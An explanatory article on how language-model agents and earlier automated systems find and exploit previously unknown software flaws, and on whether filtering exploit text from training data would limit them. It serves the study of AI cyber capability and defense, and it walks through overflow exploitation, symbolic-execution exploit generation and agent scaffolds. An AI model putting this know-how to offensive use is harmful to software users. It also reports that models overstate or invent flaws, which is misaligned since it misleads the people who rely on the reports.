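# Previously unknown software vulnerabilities found by language-model agents

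## What is a previously unknown vulnerability, and why does it matter whether the model had read about it?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid. People have looked for vulnerabilities for decades by reading code and running automatic tools. Since 2024 they have also used agents, which are language models that plan, run tools, read the results and continue without step-by-step human direction. In 2024 Google's agent Big Sleep reported new vulnerabilities in real software, starting with one in the database engine SQLite. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), recounts that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious new vulnerabilities.

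These discoveries bear on whether an AI developer could make a language model less dangerous by removing exploit text from its training corpus, the enormous collection of documents the model learns from. Exploit text is material about particular flaws and how to use them, such as advisories, write-ups and attack code. Removing it could make a model less dangerous if models find flaws because they have read about them, but would achieve much less if they work flaws out from the code in front of them.

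### A flaw in sixteen bytes

Suppose a programmer writes a small chat server in C, a programming language that leaves memory management to the programmer. To set a nickname, a user sends a message containing one byte that gives the nickname's length, followed by the nickname itself. The server sets aside a 16-byte buffer (a stretch of memory) and copies into it as many bytes as the length byte specifies. The programmer assumed that nobody would want a nickname longer than 16 bytes, so the server doesn't check the length before copying.

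A message with a length of 5 does no harm. If the length is 40, the server fills its 16 bytes and writes the other 24 over whatever comes next in memory. If that space is empty, nobody notices. If it holds data the server needs, the server crashes. If the next byte records whether the user is an administrator, the sender can set it. Adding one line that rejects any length above 16 fixes the problem.

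The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, count a weakness as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the surplus bytes could only ever land in unused memory, the missing check would be an ordinary bug.

### From discovery to installation

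*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for security reports, divides the life of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A flaw in the chat server can go through all six.

A finder discovers the flaw by noticing that the copying code never compares the length field with 16. At first this is only a suspicion, because another part of the server might reject long messages before they reach that code. To check, the finder sends a message with the length set to 40 and observes the illegal write. That message is a proof of vulnerability, which shows that the flaw is real but gives the sender no control over anything. An exploit uses the flaw to gain an effect, here by choosing the surplus bytes so that the sender becomes an administrator. In real software,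 turning a proof of vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, because compilers and operating systems add obstacles such as shuffling where code and data lie in memory.

The finder then reports the flaw to the people who maintain the server. They check the report, rank it against their other work, and write and test a patch. Meanwhile the finder normally keeps the flaw secret for a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Lbath and colleagues point out that this custom assumes discoveries are rare enough that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw before the patch is out. They cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held unknown flaws in a year. That figure probably won't hold once many people can run the same agent on the same code. AI companies have chosen different waiting periods. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered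 vulnerabilities* shortens the period to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* leaves it open-ended by default.

Once the flaw is public it gets a CVE record, the catalogue entry with its identifier. Under the CVE Program's rules, the organization that assigned the identifier must publish the record within 72 hours of disclosing it, and should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. (The same rules exclude flaws that somebody planted for teaching, so the chat server has to pass for a real product here.)

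Software can remain vulnerable after a patch is released. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Another found that companies can take over half a year to install a client-software patch on 90% of their machines. Producing patches has recently become a bottleneck too. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws across 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

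Each of these stages produces a different amount of text. Before public disclosure, descriptions of the flaw are normally confined to private reports and notes. Disclosure adds an advisory, a CVE record, often a write-up by the finder, and sometimes working attack code. An open-source patch also shows careful readers where the mistake was. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no documents entered its training data. A model whose cutoff is earlier than all of this material cannot have learned the flaw from it.

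### Unknown to whom?

A previously unknown vulnerability, or zero-day, is a flaw that nobody had reported to the software's developers when it was found. A known vulnerability, or N-day, is already public, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, makes much the same distinction.

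The press and the threat-intelligence industry often use "zero-day" in a different sense. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only flaws that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. By that definition, Google's analysts tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The nickname flaw would not count unless someone used it to attack a chat server. A flaw that the vendor had known about for months but had not fixed could count. Headline writers mix the two senses. In *Two Definitions of Zero Day Apparently*, the security blogger Jericho (2024) criticized several outlets for their tallies of zero-days in Google's Chrome browser. Some of the flaws came from a hacking contest whose organizers tell the vendor first, which disqualifies them under Jericho's stricter definition.

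Only the sense that concerns discovery matters for a question about training data. What a model could have read depends largely on whether anyone had described the flaw, and has little to do with whether criminals had used it. When a model writes an exploit for a known flaw, an observer can hardly tell skill from memory. Carlini and colleagues give this as a main reason for moving their tests to unknown flaws. They argue that if nobody knew of a bug, the model cannot have recalled it from its training data.

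Testing an agent on flaws fixed after its model's training cutoff is a weaker version of the same test. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that sort real warnings from false alarms, used flaws that five open-source projects fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. The agent scored 95.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of reported findings that are real) with the share of real flaws caught. This is decent evidence that the agent was not reciting advisories, though the model may still have read older copies of the same code or older discussions of the same kind of mistake.

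### Memory errors, logic errors and ways of checking

The nickname flaw is a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such flaws are common in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers. A logic flaw needs no memory error. Suppose the chat server also lets users change a nickname by sending an account number and a new name, but never checks that the account belongs to the sender. The code runs as its author wrote it, but anyone can rename anyone else. Attackers exploit both kinds of flaw. Memory corruption made up roughly 35% of the exploited flaws that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025, and missing permission checks and faulty designs were common among the others.

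The two kinds differ in how easily a machine can recognize them. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes, and it would soon find the nickname flaw. One byte has 256 possible values and 239 of them exceed 16, so a fuzzer that picks the length at random overruns the buffer with about 93% of its messages. If the surplus bytes land in unused memory, however, the server keeps running and the fuzzer records nothing. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program at an illegal one.

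The flaw would be much harder to trigger if the server ran its copying code only when a message started with a particular four-byte value. Blind guessing would produce that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, but anyone who read the source would see it immediately. Modern fuzzers do much better than blind guessing, but the example shows why a system that can read code might find flaws that random inputs miss.

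A sanitizer is an example of an oracle, an automatic check on whether a suspected flaw is real. Language models need oracles even more than fuzzers do, because a model can write a fluent, detailed report of a flaw that does not exist, whereas a fuzzer starts from a crash that did occur. Carlini and colleagues regard AddressSanitizer as a perfect filter for separating real memory errors from false reports. They concede that they lose this near-perfect check with logic flaws. AddressSanitizer cannot confirm the renaming flaw, for example, because the program does nothing illegal with memory, and someone has to know that users should not rename each other.

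A model's scaffold is the software around it that supplies its tools, targets, prompts and checks. Anthropic's tests used a simple scaffold that placed the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, with a prompt that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. Cutting off the internet is a safety measure, and it also prevents the agent from looking up an advisory during the test, which it could otherwise do even if its developer had removed that advisory from the training data.

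### What an AI developer could take out

AI developers have two main ways to keep exploit text from shaping a model. They can filter it out before training, or they can train on everything and then try to make the model unlearn that text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data to remove biology knowledge, as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They used a keyword list to find suspect documents and, in one version, a small classifier to decide which suspect documents to remove from the last phase of training. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. The filtered models lacked the target knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to reteach the subject with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times better than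 models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

Unlearning has a poorer record. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes: the model stops giving an answer under ordinary prompts, its internal traces of the knowledge fade, or it truly forgets and is equivalent to a model that never saw the material. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, but they found no method that achieves it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note that further training can rapidly undo unlearning and that filtering resists this better. They report that active suppression during the original training resists it better still, at least for medical knowledge.

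Filtering's success with biology may not carry over to security. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. Knowledge of a virus's mutations fits that description, but the ability to find software flaws may not. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capability, which arises when a model combines many individually harmless pieces of knowledge. One of their examples is a model that reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts. They add that removing knowledge can hurt defenders, because a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognize and avoid them.

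The chat server illustrates their worry. To find its flaw, a reader needs to know only what any introduction to C explains, that a buffer has a fixed size and that copying past its end damages whatever comes next. The remaining evidence is in the source code the agent is given, and models can use what they are given even if their training data was filtered. If models can reason this way about real software, there is a limit to what removing exploit text can prevent, and where that limit lies is the central question about the discoveries made since 2024. The limit may differ between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Taking over a hardened operating system can require techniques that specialists developed over years, and a model that had never read about those techniques would have to invent them.

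Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. That statement concerns the company's aims and does not establish how much exploit text was in the model's training data.

A training corpus may hold four things that could help a model find a given flaw:

- (a) A report of this very flaw, such as an advisory about the unchecked length field in the chat server.
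- (b) The same flaw in copied code. The server's author may have taken the copying routine from an older project, where somebody later found the mistake, fixed it and wrote it up. The CVE Program requires a single identifier for all products that share the vulnerable code, yet the chat server's developers may never have heard of the problem.
- (c) General knowledge of flaw types and exploit techniques: what a buffer overflow is, where programmers tend to make one, how attackers have turned others into control of a machine.
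- (d) Only code and programming knowledge, meaning language manuals, tutorials and a great many programs, most of which do check the length.

Deleting (a) has little downside, but it does nothing about flaws that no one has described. A filter on exploit text is meant to remove (c), but it would also remove write-ups of the kind in (b). Removing (d) would leave a model that can't program.

A previously unknown flaw rules out only (a), and only if nobody had described the flaw somewhere public that the developers never read. The argument from unknown flaws is therefore sound but limited, because a discovery can be new to everyone and still draw heavily on (b) or (c). *AgentXploit* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against AI agents, shows how hard it is to exclude (b) and (c). Its experiments used public vulnerabilities. One of them stripped identifiers, comments and original file paths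 from the code, and the main test counted an attack only if it ran and an external verifier accepted it. The paper still acknowledges that "memorized implementation patterns or exploit strategies may still contribute."

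## How did machines find and exploit unknown flaws before language models?

Before language models, automatic systems looked for flaws by searching through a program's possible behaviour. At their best, they produced a working exploit for a flaw that nobody had reported. These systems were not trained on text, so their record shows the limits of search without a text corpus. With a language model, people outside the company that built it can't be quite sure what its training data included.

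### Fuzzing with feedback

A blind fuzzer throws random messages at the chat server and learns nothing from the ones that fail to crash it. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each message reaches, and builds on the messages that get further. One such fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), runs in a loop:

1. The tester supplies one or more ordinary inputs, such as a valid nickname message.
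2. The fuzzer picks an input and changes it slightly, for example by flipping a bit or overwriting a byte.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and records every jump from one block of code to another.
4. If the run includes a jump that no earlier input caused, the fuzzer keeps the input for further changes. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a possible flaw. Either way it goes back to step 2.

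Suppose the chat server again requires a four-byte value at the start of each message, but checks it one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A correct first byte takes the program one comparison further, so the fuzzer keeps that message and works on the next byte. At about 256 guesses per byte, it needs roughly a thousand guesses instead of the billions that blind guessing would take. But if the server compares all four bytes at once, a message with three correct bytes takes the same route through the code as a message with none, so the fuzzer loses this advantage.

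### Solving for an input

Symbolic execution gets past such checks by treating them as equations. The tool runs the program with variables in place of actual input. At each branch, it records the conditions the variables must meet for the program to go each way. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, then returns an input that sends the program down the chosen path.

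Suppose the server reads the first four bytes of a message as a number *v*, computes 3*v* + 5, and continues only if the result is 3,000,002. The next byte, *n*, gives the length of the nickname, and the server copies *n* bytes into its 16-byte buffer. A message must satisfy 3*v* + 5 = 3,000,002 to reach the copying code and *n* > 16 to overrun the buffer. The solver returns *v* = 999,999 and, say, *n* = 17, so the tool has found a proof of vulnerability without guessing: a message with those values.

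If the byte after the buffer records whether the user is an administrator, as before, with 1 meaning yes, the nickname's seventeenth byte overwrites it. To build an exploit, the tool adds the constraint that the seventeenth byte equals 1 and runs the solver again.

The procedure requires the program, a rule that writes must stay inside their buffers, and a definition of the attacker's goal, but not a description of the flaw.

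### The first exploit generators

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, began with an easier version of the problem, in which the attacker has both the flawed program and the patch. Many patches add a missing check on the input, so an input that fails the new check is likely to harm the old program.

One tool compares a program with its patched version, finds the check that the patch added and solves for an input that fails it. In the running example, a program adds 2 to an even input or 3 to an odd one and reserves that many bytes of memory. It uses 32-bit numbers, which wrap round to 0 after 4,294,967,295. The sum wraps for the three largest inputs, so the program reserves only two bytes or none at all. The patch adds a check that the sum is greater than the input. The only even input that fails this check is 4,294,967,294.

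The researchers applied this to patches for five Microsoft programs, without source code, and produced an exploit for every one. The quickest took 28 seconds and the slowest a little over six minutes, including the time to compare versions. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws. They used "exploit" broadly, to mean any input that breaks a chosen safety rule. Three of the five exploits at first only crashed the program, and the researchers had to launch them repeatedly before one took control. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that turning a patch into a fully functional exploit takes many steps and that the paper automates one of them. That objection is reasonable for the crashes, but less so for the exploit that read files in a web server's protected folders, which is already an attack.

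A patch gives away the location of the flaw, so these results concern exploitation and say little about discovery. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, did without the patch. Their system explores a program's source code symbolically until it finds an illegal memory write or a similar error. It then runs the compiled program on an input that triggers the error, to learn how memory is really laid out. This matters because a compiler may round a 10-byte buffer up to 16 bytes, so that copying 12 bytes into it does no damage. Finally the system looks for an input *x* that satisfies

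bug(*x*) ∧ exploit(*x*),

where "bug" collects the conditions for reaching the error and "exploit" the conditions for seizing control. It runs the result and checks that a shell opens, meaning a prompt from which the attacker can issue commands.

The system produced 16 exploits in 14 open-source programs, in under two minutes on average. Two exploited flaws that nobody had reported. Both of these flaws involved environment variables, which are settings a user passes to a program at launch, and the researchers conceded that attacks through these are "not terribly exciting". The researchers had picked the 14 programs from public advisories, so they knew each one had a flaw, and the results can't be used to estimate the system's success rate on software in general. Ten of the exploits needed no help from the user. Five needed a hint about how the input begins (for a mail server, that it contains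 an "@" sign), and one needed a nearly complete web request.

The system's designers also gave it four attack recipes and about 20 ready-made fragments of code for opening a shell. This is general knowledge of exploit techniques, one of the kinds of material that might help a language model. The system worked out everything specific to the program, including which input reaches the flaw, how far the input must overrun the buffer and what must go at each position. So a system could produce an exploit for an unreported flaw by combining the meaning of the program's code with a search and a short list of techniques.

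Avgerinos and colleagues went further and concluded that untrained attackers could now find new flaws and exploit them. A reader who signed as dave replied on a public mailing list that such a claim needs "something other than just optimism". Their system needed source code, and it did not try to defeat address randomization, which changes where a program's parts sit in memory, or protections that stop a program from running code placed among its data. A year later the same group removed at least the need for source code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes a system that works on compiled programs and attaches a working exploit to every flaw it reports.

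### The Cyber Grand Challenge

A descendant of that system, also called Mayhem, won the largest public test of these methods, the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched the contest in 2013 for cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch flaws without human help. More than 100 teams registered.

The Cyber Grand Challenge's qualifying round in June 2015 gave each system 24 hours with 131 purpose-built programs. A crash was enough to count as an exploit. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security company's system found flaws in 65 programs but came ninth, two places short of the final. A system from the University of California at Santa Barbara crashed only 42 but qualified, helped by patches that did not slow the programs down much. According to *Mechanical Phish* (2018), the system's builders,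 Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, had put it together in two and a half weeks.

The target programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. Programs use system calls to get services from an operating system, and a symbolic execution tool needs a model of what each call does. DECREE has only seven, compared with more than 300 in Linux. They let a program send and receive data, wait for data, obtain and release memory, get random numbers and stop. DECREE has no files. The programs were new, but some had flaws resembling famous ones, including the one behind the SQL Slammer worm. Fraze describes a dice game that stores its rolls in a fixed-size array and corrupts memory if the player goes beyond 16 rounds. The overflowing values come from a random-number generator that the game seeds with the player's name, so an attacker has little control over them.

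**Proof.** In the final, a crash no longer sufficed. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, the Santa Barbara team's own account, explains that a system could prove a flaw in either of two ways:

- It could crash the program with chosen values in the instruction pointer, which determines what code runs next, and in one other register. The organizers set the values at the time of the attack, and the system had to control at least 20 bits of each. A random crash would match 40 bits about once in a trillion tries.
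- It could read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret random data in the program's memory.

These rules made a very strict oracle, since a system could hardly pass by luck.

In each round, a team's score for each program was the product of three numbers. Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival had exploited the team's copy in that round and 1 otherwise. The third number rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents whose copies the team exploited. A team that left a program unpatched and was not exploited earned 100 × 2 × 1 = 200, and one that also exploited all six opponents earned 400. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, so the team scored 0 for it in that round.

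The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, with an air gap between the machines and their makers. It ran for a little over nine hours and used 82 sets of programs. Team Shellphish give these results:

| Team | System | Points | Program sets it exploited | Program sets on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| TECHx | Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
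| Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| DeepRed | Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| CodeJitsu | Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| CSDS | Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Disekt | Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

The points are a poor guide to offensive skill. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize although a fault kept it offline for most of the second half. It had already exploited ten program sets by then, and it lost few points to the downtime caused by patching because it patched only ten programs all day. Mechanical Phish exploited more sets than any other system, but it also produced patches for 78 of the 82 sets. It had to withdraw 17 patches that broke or slowed the programs, and it lost about 17,000 points to downtime. Its makers later calculated that a team that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678 points and taken third place from Mechanical Phish.

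*DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes in full a message from Chris Eagle that gives totals across all seven teams. The systems proved flaws in 20 of the 82 sets, about a quarter. Most were stack overflows, simple overruns like the one in the nickname example. Eagle counted only one legitimate success against the heap, the area from which programs request memory as they run.

In at least five of those 20 sets, the systems found flaws that the programmers had not intended. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) quotes an organizer who was amazed that a machine had examined a program nobody had seen before, found an unplanned flaw and patched it within five minutes. These unintended flaws are the contest's most informative result for a question about training data, because nobody had designed them to suit the machines.

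Mayhem then entered the contest for human teams at DEF CON, a hacker convention held the same week, and came last of 15. Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that it scored 72,047, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, and that it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Brumley, who ran the company behind Mayhem and mentored the winning human team, recalls that Mayhem took a fraction of a second to exploit a line of code that the humans had suspected but could not work out how to exploit. The exploit depended on a combination of branches and program states too complicated for a person to follow.

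### Where the search ran out

Every yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths through a program, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion. Researchers call this path explosion. Brumley and colleagues encountered it in 2008 with a flaw in Windows networking code. When they analysed two functions in full, they found 496 paths and the solver took 23 seconds. Adding one more function raised the number to 10,416, and the solver ran out of memory.

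The contest systems reduced path explosion by combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. Mechanical Phish ran the fuzzer AFL until it found interesting inputs, then traced only those inputs symbolically, looking for branches that AFL had not yet taken. The solver supplied an input for each new branch, and AFL carried on from there. All seven finalists used AFL. In Mayhem, fuzzing found 67% of the flaws and symbolic execution 33%, though Brumley notes that the fuzzer often succeeded only after symbolic execution had brought it to a promising part of the code. Combining the methods postpones path explosion, but a large program can still have far more branches than any system has time to solve.

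The simplified targets helped a great deal as well. Team Shellphish thought that DECREE, more than anything else, was what made the contest possible with the technology of the time. Mechanical Phish could handle Linux programs only if they kept to a very small number of system calls. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest with DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert, and expected their system to do about as well on real software as those cars would have done in a city. (DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025, used real open-source projects.)

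Machines could also exploit some ordinary software. Brumley reports running Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs and wrote exploits that opened a shell for 250 of them, fewer than 2%, at about $21 per exploit. A shell is of little use to an attacker unless the program has privileges the attacker lacks or accepts input from strangers, and Brumley does not say how many of the 250 met that condition. In 2016, the year Mayhem won its contest, a hacker known as Loki exploited new flaws in Chrome, Edge and Safari on fully updated computers, and none of the contest systems had shown a comparable ability.

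Browsers and modern operating systems have defences that the contest programs mostly lacked. DECREE let programs run code from the stack by default, so a system could often place its own code there and jump to it. Mechanical Phish could also reuse fragments of a program's existing code to get round partial defences that rivals added, but its designers had to build in that technique. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan found that exploit generation before 2016 was mostly limited to stack overflows in file parsers and network services. Heelan doubted that such systems could be extended to more complex flaws, other kinds of software or programs with modern protections.

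Logic flaws were hard to detect for a different reason. A symbolic execution tool can construct the request that renames another user, but like a sanitizer it won't report the request unless someone has supplied the rule it breaks. Brumley says more generally that a machine of this sort looks only for the kinds of flaw its makers programmed it to look for. The 2008 work did include one logic flaw, in the web server with the protected folders. The server blocked requests that used forward slashes but not ones that used backslashes. The tool could attack this flaw because Microsoft's patch had supplied the missing rule, and even then the researchers had no automatic check for stolen files and had to confirm the result by hand.

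## How does a language-model agent find an unknown flaw?

A language-model agent finds flaws by reading code and testing its guesses on the running program. The contest systems could test inputs far faster, but they looked only for violations of rules that their makers had supplied. A model can often infer the rules itself. For example, models have read many programs that check that an account belongs to the sender before changing it, so a model can notice when a function that changes a user's nickname lacks this check. But a model can also infer a rule that doesn't exist, or miss a check in another file, and then write a convincing report of a flaw that isn't there. Much of the scaffold around the model exists to catch such reports.

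A full search has seven steps, shown here for the chat server that never checks a nickname's length:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | The project's list of files | The file that handles messages from strangers | The flaw may sit in a file that looks dull |
| Read | That file and the functions it uses | An account of how a message travels through the server | There may be more code than the model can take in |
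| Form a hypothesis | That account | "A length above 16 overruns the buffer" | Another part of the server may already reject long messages |
| Run or debug | A test message with a length of 40 | A crash, or nothing | The server may not run without some missing component |
| Check against an oracle | The same message, with AddressSanitizer on | A record of an illegal write, or none | The test may bypass the server's normal entry point |
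| Write a report | The message and the record | The cause, the effect and steps to reproduce it | The report may duplicate another or overstate the danger |
| Have a second agent judge | The report and the source code | Acceptance or rejection | The judge may make the same mistake as the finder |

An agent usually goes round the middle steps many times, because most hypotheses are wrong.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

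Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, began building such a loop in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) named their framework Naptime because it might let them nap while it did their work. It gave the model four tools:

- A code browser showed the source of any function and every place that used it.
- A Python interpreter did exact calculations and built complicated inputs.
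- A debugger ran the program, paused it at chosen lines and showed the values in memory. The framework built the program with AddressSanitizer, so illegal memory accesses stopped it.
- A reporter let the agent give up or declare success. If it declared success, a separate controller checked whether the program had really crashed.

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small test programs from Meta. Meta's researchers had shown each model a whole source file and accepted only an answer, with no reasoning. They had concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tasks. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's method, the model scored 0.02 with one attempt per task and 0.20 with twenty. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Most of the improvement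 therefore came from letting the model reason and experiment, and the rest from giving it more attempts. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.21 after twenty attempts with the tools, about the same as without them.

These tasks were easy in one important way, because every program contained a flaw and the agent always knew how to send it input. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

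### The SQLite flaw

By October 2024 Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and its developers wanted to try it on real software. According to Google Project Zero, they collected recent commits (recorded code changes) from the database engine SQLite and discarded the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent a commit's message and the lines it had changed, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain.

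The team used variant analysis, the search for new flaws that resemble one already known or fixed. They chose it because attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws, and because a starting point makes the task much less ambiguous for a model. So people had picked both the program and the starting point.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and began with a change to the way SQLite plans queries. When a query sets a condition on a column, SQLite stores the column's number. A condition on a row's identifier has no ordinary column, so SQLite stores −1 instead, and any code that uses the number has to handle that value. One function failed to handle it, subtracting 1 and using the result, −2, as a position in a seven-entry array, which made it write to memory before the start of the array. In the team's tests, the write damaged a memory address that the function was about to use, and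 the team judged the flaw probably exploitable.

The agent first suspected two functions that the commit had affected, and ran a modified version of a test that came with the commit. The test failed because it needed an add-on that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the source for a built-in table that could replace the add-on, chose one that generates series of numbers, and wrote a new query. The query reached the code the agent suspected and continued into the faulty function, where the program stopped.

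Before the crash, the agent had only a vague idea that SQLite was mishandling conditions. Afterward, it worked out the role of −1, wrote a query to target it precisely, and produced a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to the developers.

The oracle in this case was an assertion that SQLite's programmers had written, which stopped the program unless the column position was between 0 and 2. Such assertions usually run only in test builds, and SQLite's release builds leave this one out. The agent's crash therefore proved only that the position could fall outside this range, and the researchers had to examine a release build to learn that this corrupted memory.

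The final query was short, so the team asked why years of fuzzing had missed the flaw. Google's public fuzzing service tested SQLite without the series-generating table, and another fuzzing setup contained an older, unaffected version of the function. A third setup covered the right program, but hardly anyone seemed to use it. The team ran AFL on that program for 150 CPU-hours, with sample inputs that contained the necessary keywords, and did not find the flaw. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary didn't help much either. Reaching new code was a poor guide to this flaw, and the fuzzer seemed to need an example very close to the crashing query.

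The comparison somewhat favours the agent because AFL is badly suited to a text language like SQL, in which most random changes produce a query that the program rejects at once. The team acknowledged this, and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

According to SC Media, the flaw was reported on October 9, 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, within hours according to SecurityWeek. The faulty code had not appeared in an official release, so ordinary users never ran it.

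The starting commit gave the agent a place to begin but didn't describe the flaw, and Google Project Zero calls the commit and the flaw only loosely related. The agent already had some knowledge of SQLite. It often used the series-generating table without first looking up which tables existed, and the team remarked that it seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did. Most of that knowledge could have come from ordinary manuals and code, which would stay in the training data even if exploit text were filtered out.

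### Searching without a starting point

The scaffold that Anthropic described in April 2026 did not give the model a starting commit. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in an isolated container and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with a one-paragraph prompt. Before the search, they asked the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or checks who is logging in gets a 5.

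They then started many agents in parallel, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-ranked files. An agent could add debugging code, run the program and revise its hypotheses as often as it chose. It finished by either stating that it had found nothing or writing a report with a proof of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. A final agent then read each report and decided whether the flaw was real and interesting.

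Big Sleep's agent had purpose-built tools and a recent code change to examine, while Anthropic's had a programmer's ordinary working environment and the name of a file. Lbath and colleagues date the transition between these two approaches to mid-2025, when agents first searched a given target and validated their findings without human intervention. Anthropic's prompt contains no hint about an earlier flaw, so its agent's discoveries cannot depend on one, though they may still depend on what the model has memorized about such flaws.

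Carlini and colleagues assigned one file to each agent partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. Narrow assignments also limit how much code enters the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Its report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), estimates that one agent session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line project before the window fills up. The software then compresses the session's history and may lose earlier findings.

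Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, measured the effect of giving a model more code. Heelan had found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and asked OpenAI's model o3 to find it without tools or a scaffold. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. Given about 12,000 lines, it succeeded in 1 of 100. (In the longer runs it also reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, which was real.)

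Agents with narrow assignments can miss flaws that arise between files or between projects. For example, a length might go unchecked because a library's developers expect the calling code to check it, while the callers' developers expect the library to do so. Cloudflare runs about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one small area. When one confirms a flaw in shared code, other agents check whether an outsider's input can reach it in each project that uses the code.

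The file ranking can also be wrong, and so can the agent's hypothesis about a file. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within a run, but found this very inefficient and recommended separate runs instead. Cloudflare's engineers complain that a model asked to find flaws will report some even when the code has none, hedged with words like "possibly" and "in theory". These hedged findings far outnumbered the solid ones.

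Agents also run into ordinary technical problems. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that agents in a later version of the company's system, which let them ask for missing tools, made 25,472 such requests across 128 repositories. One agent asked for a machine running the FreeBSD operating system so that it could confirm a flaw. Sometimes the connection to the model failed and the error arrived as ordinary text, so the system recorded an empty run as finished. The system now treats any run that finishes without findings as suspect and repeats the task.

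### Why memory errors are easy to confirm

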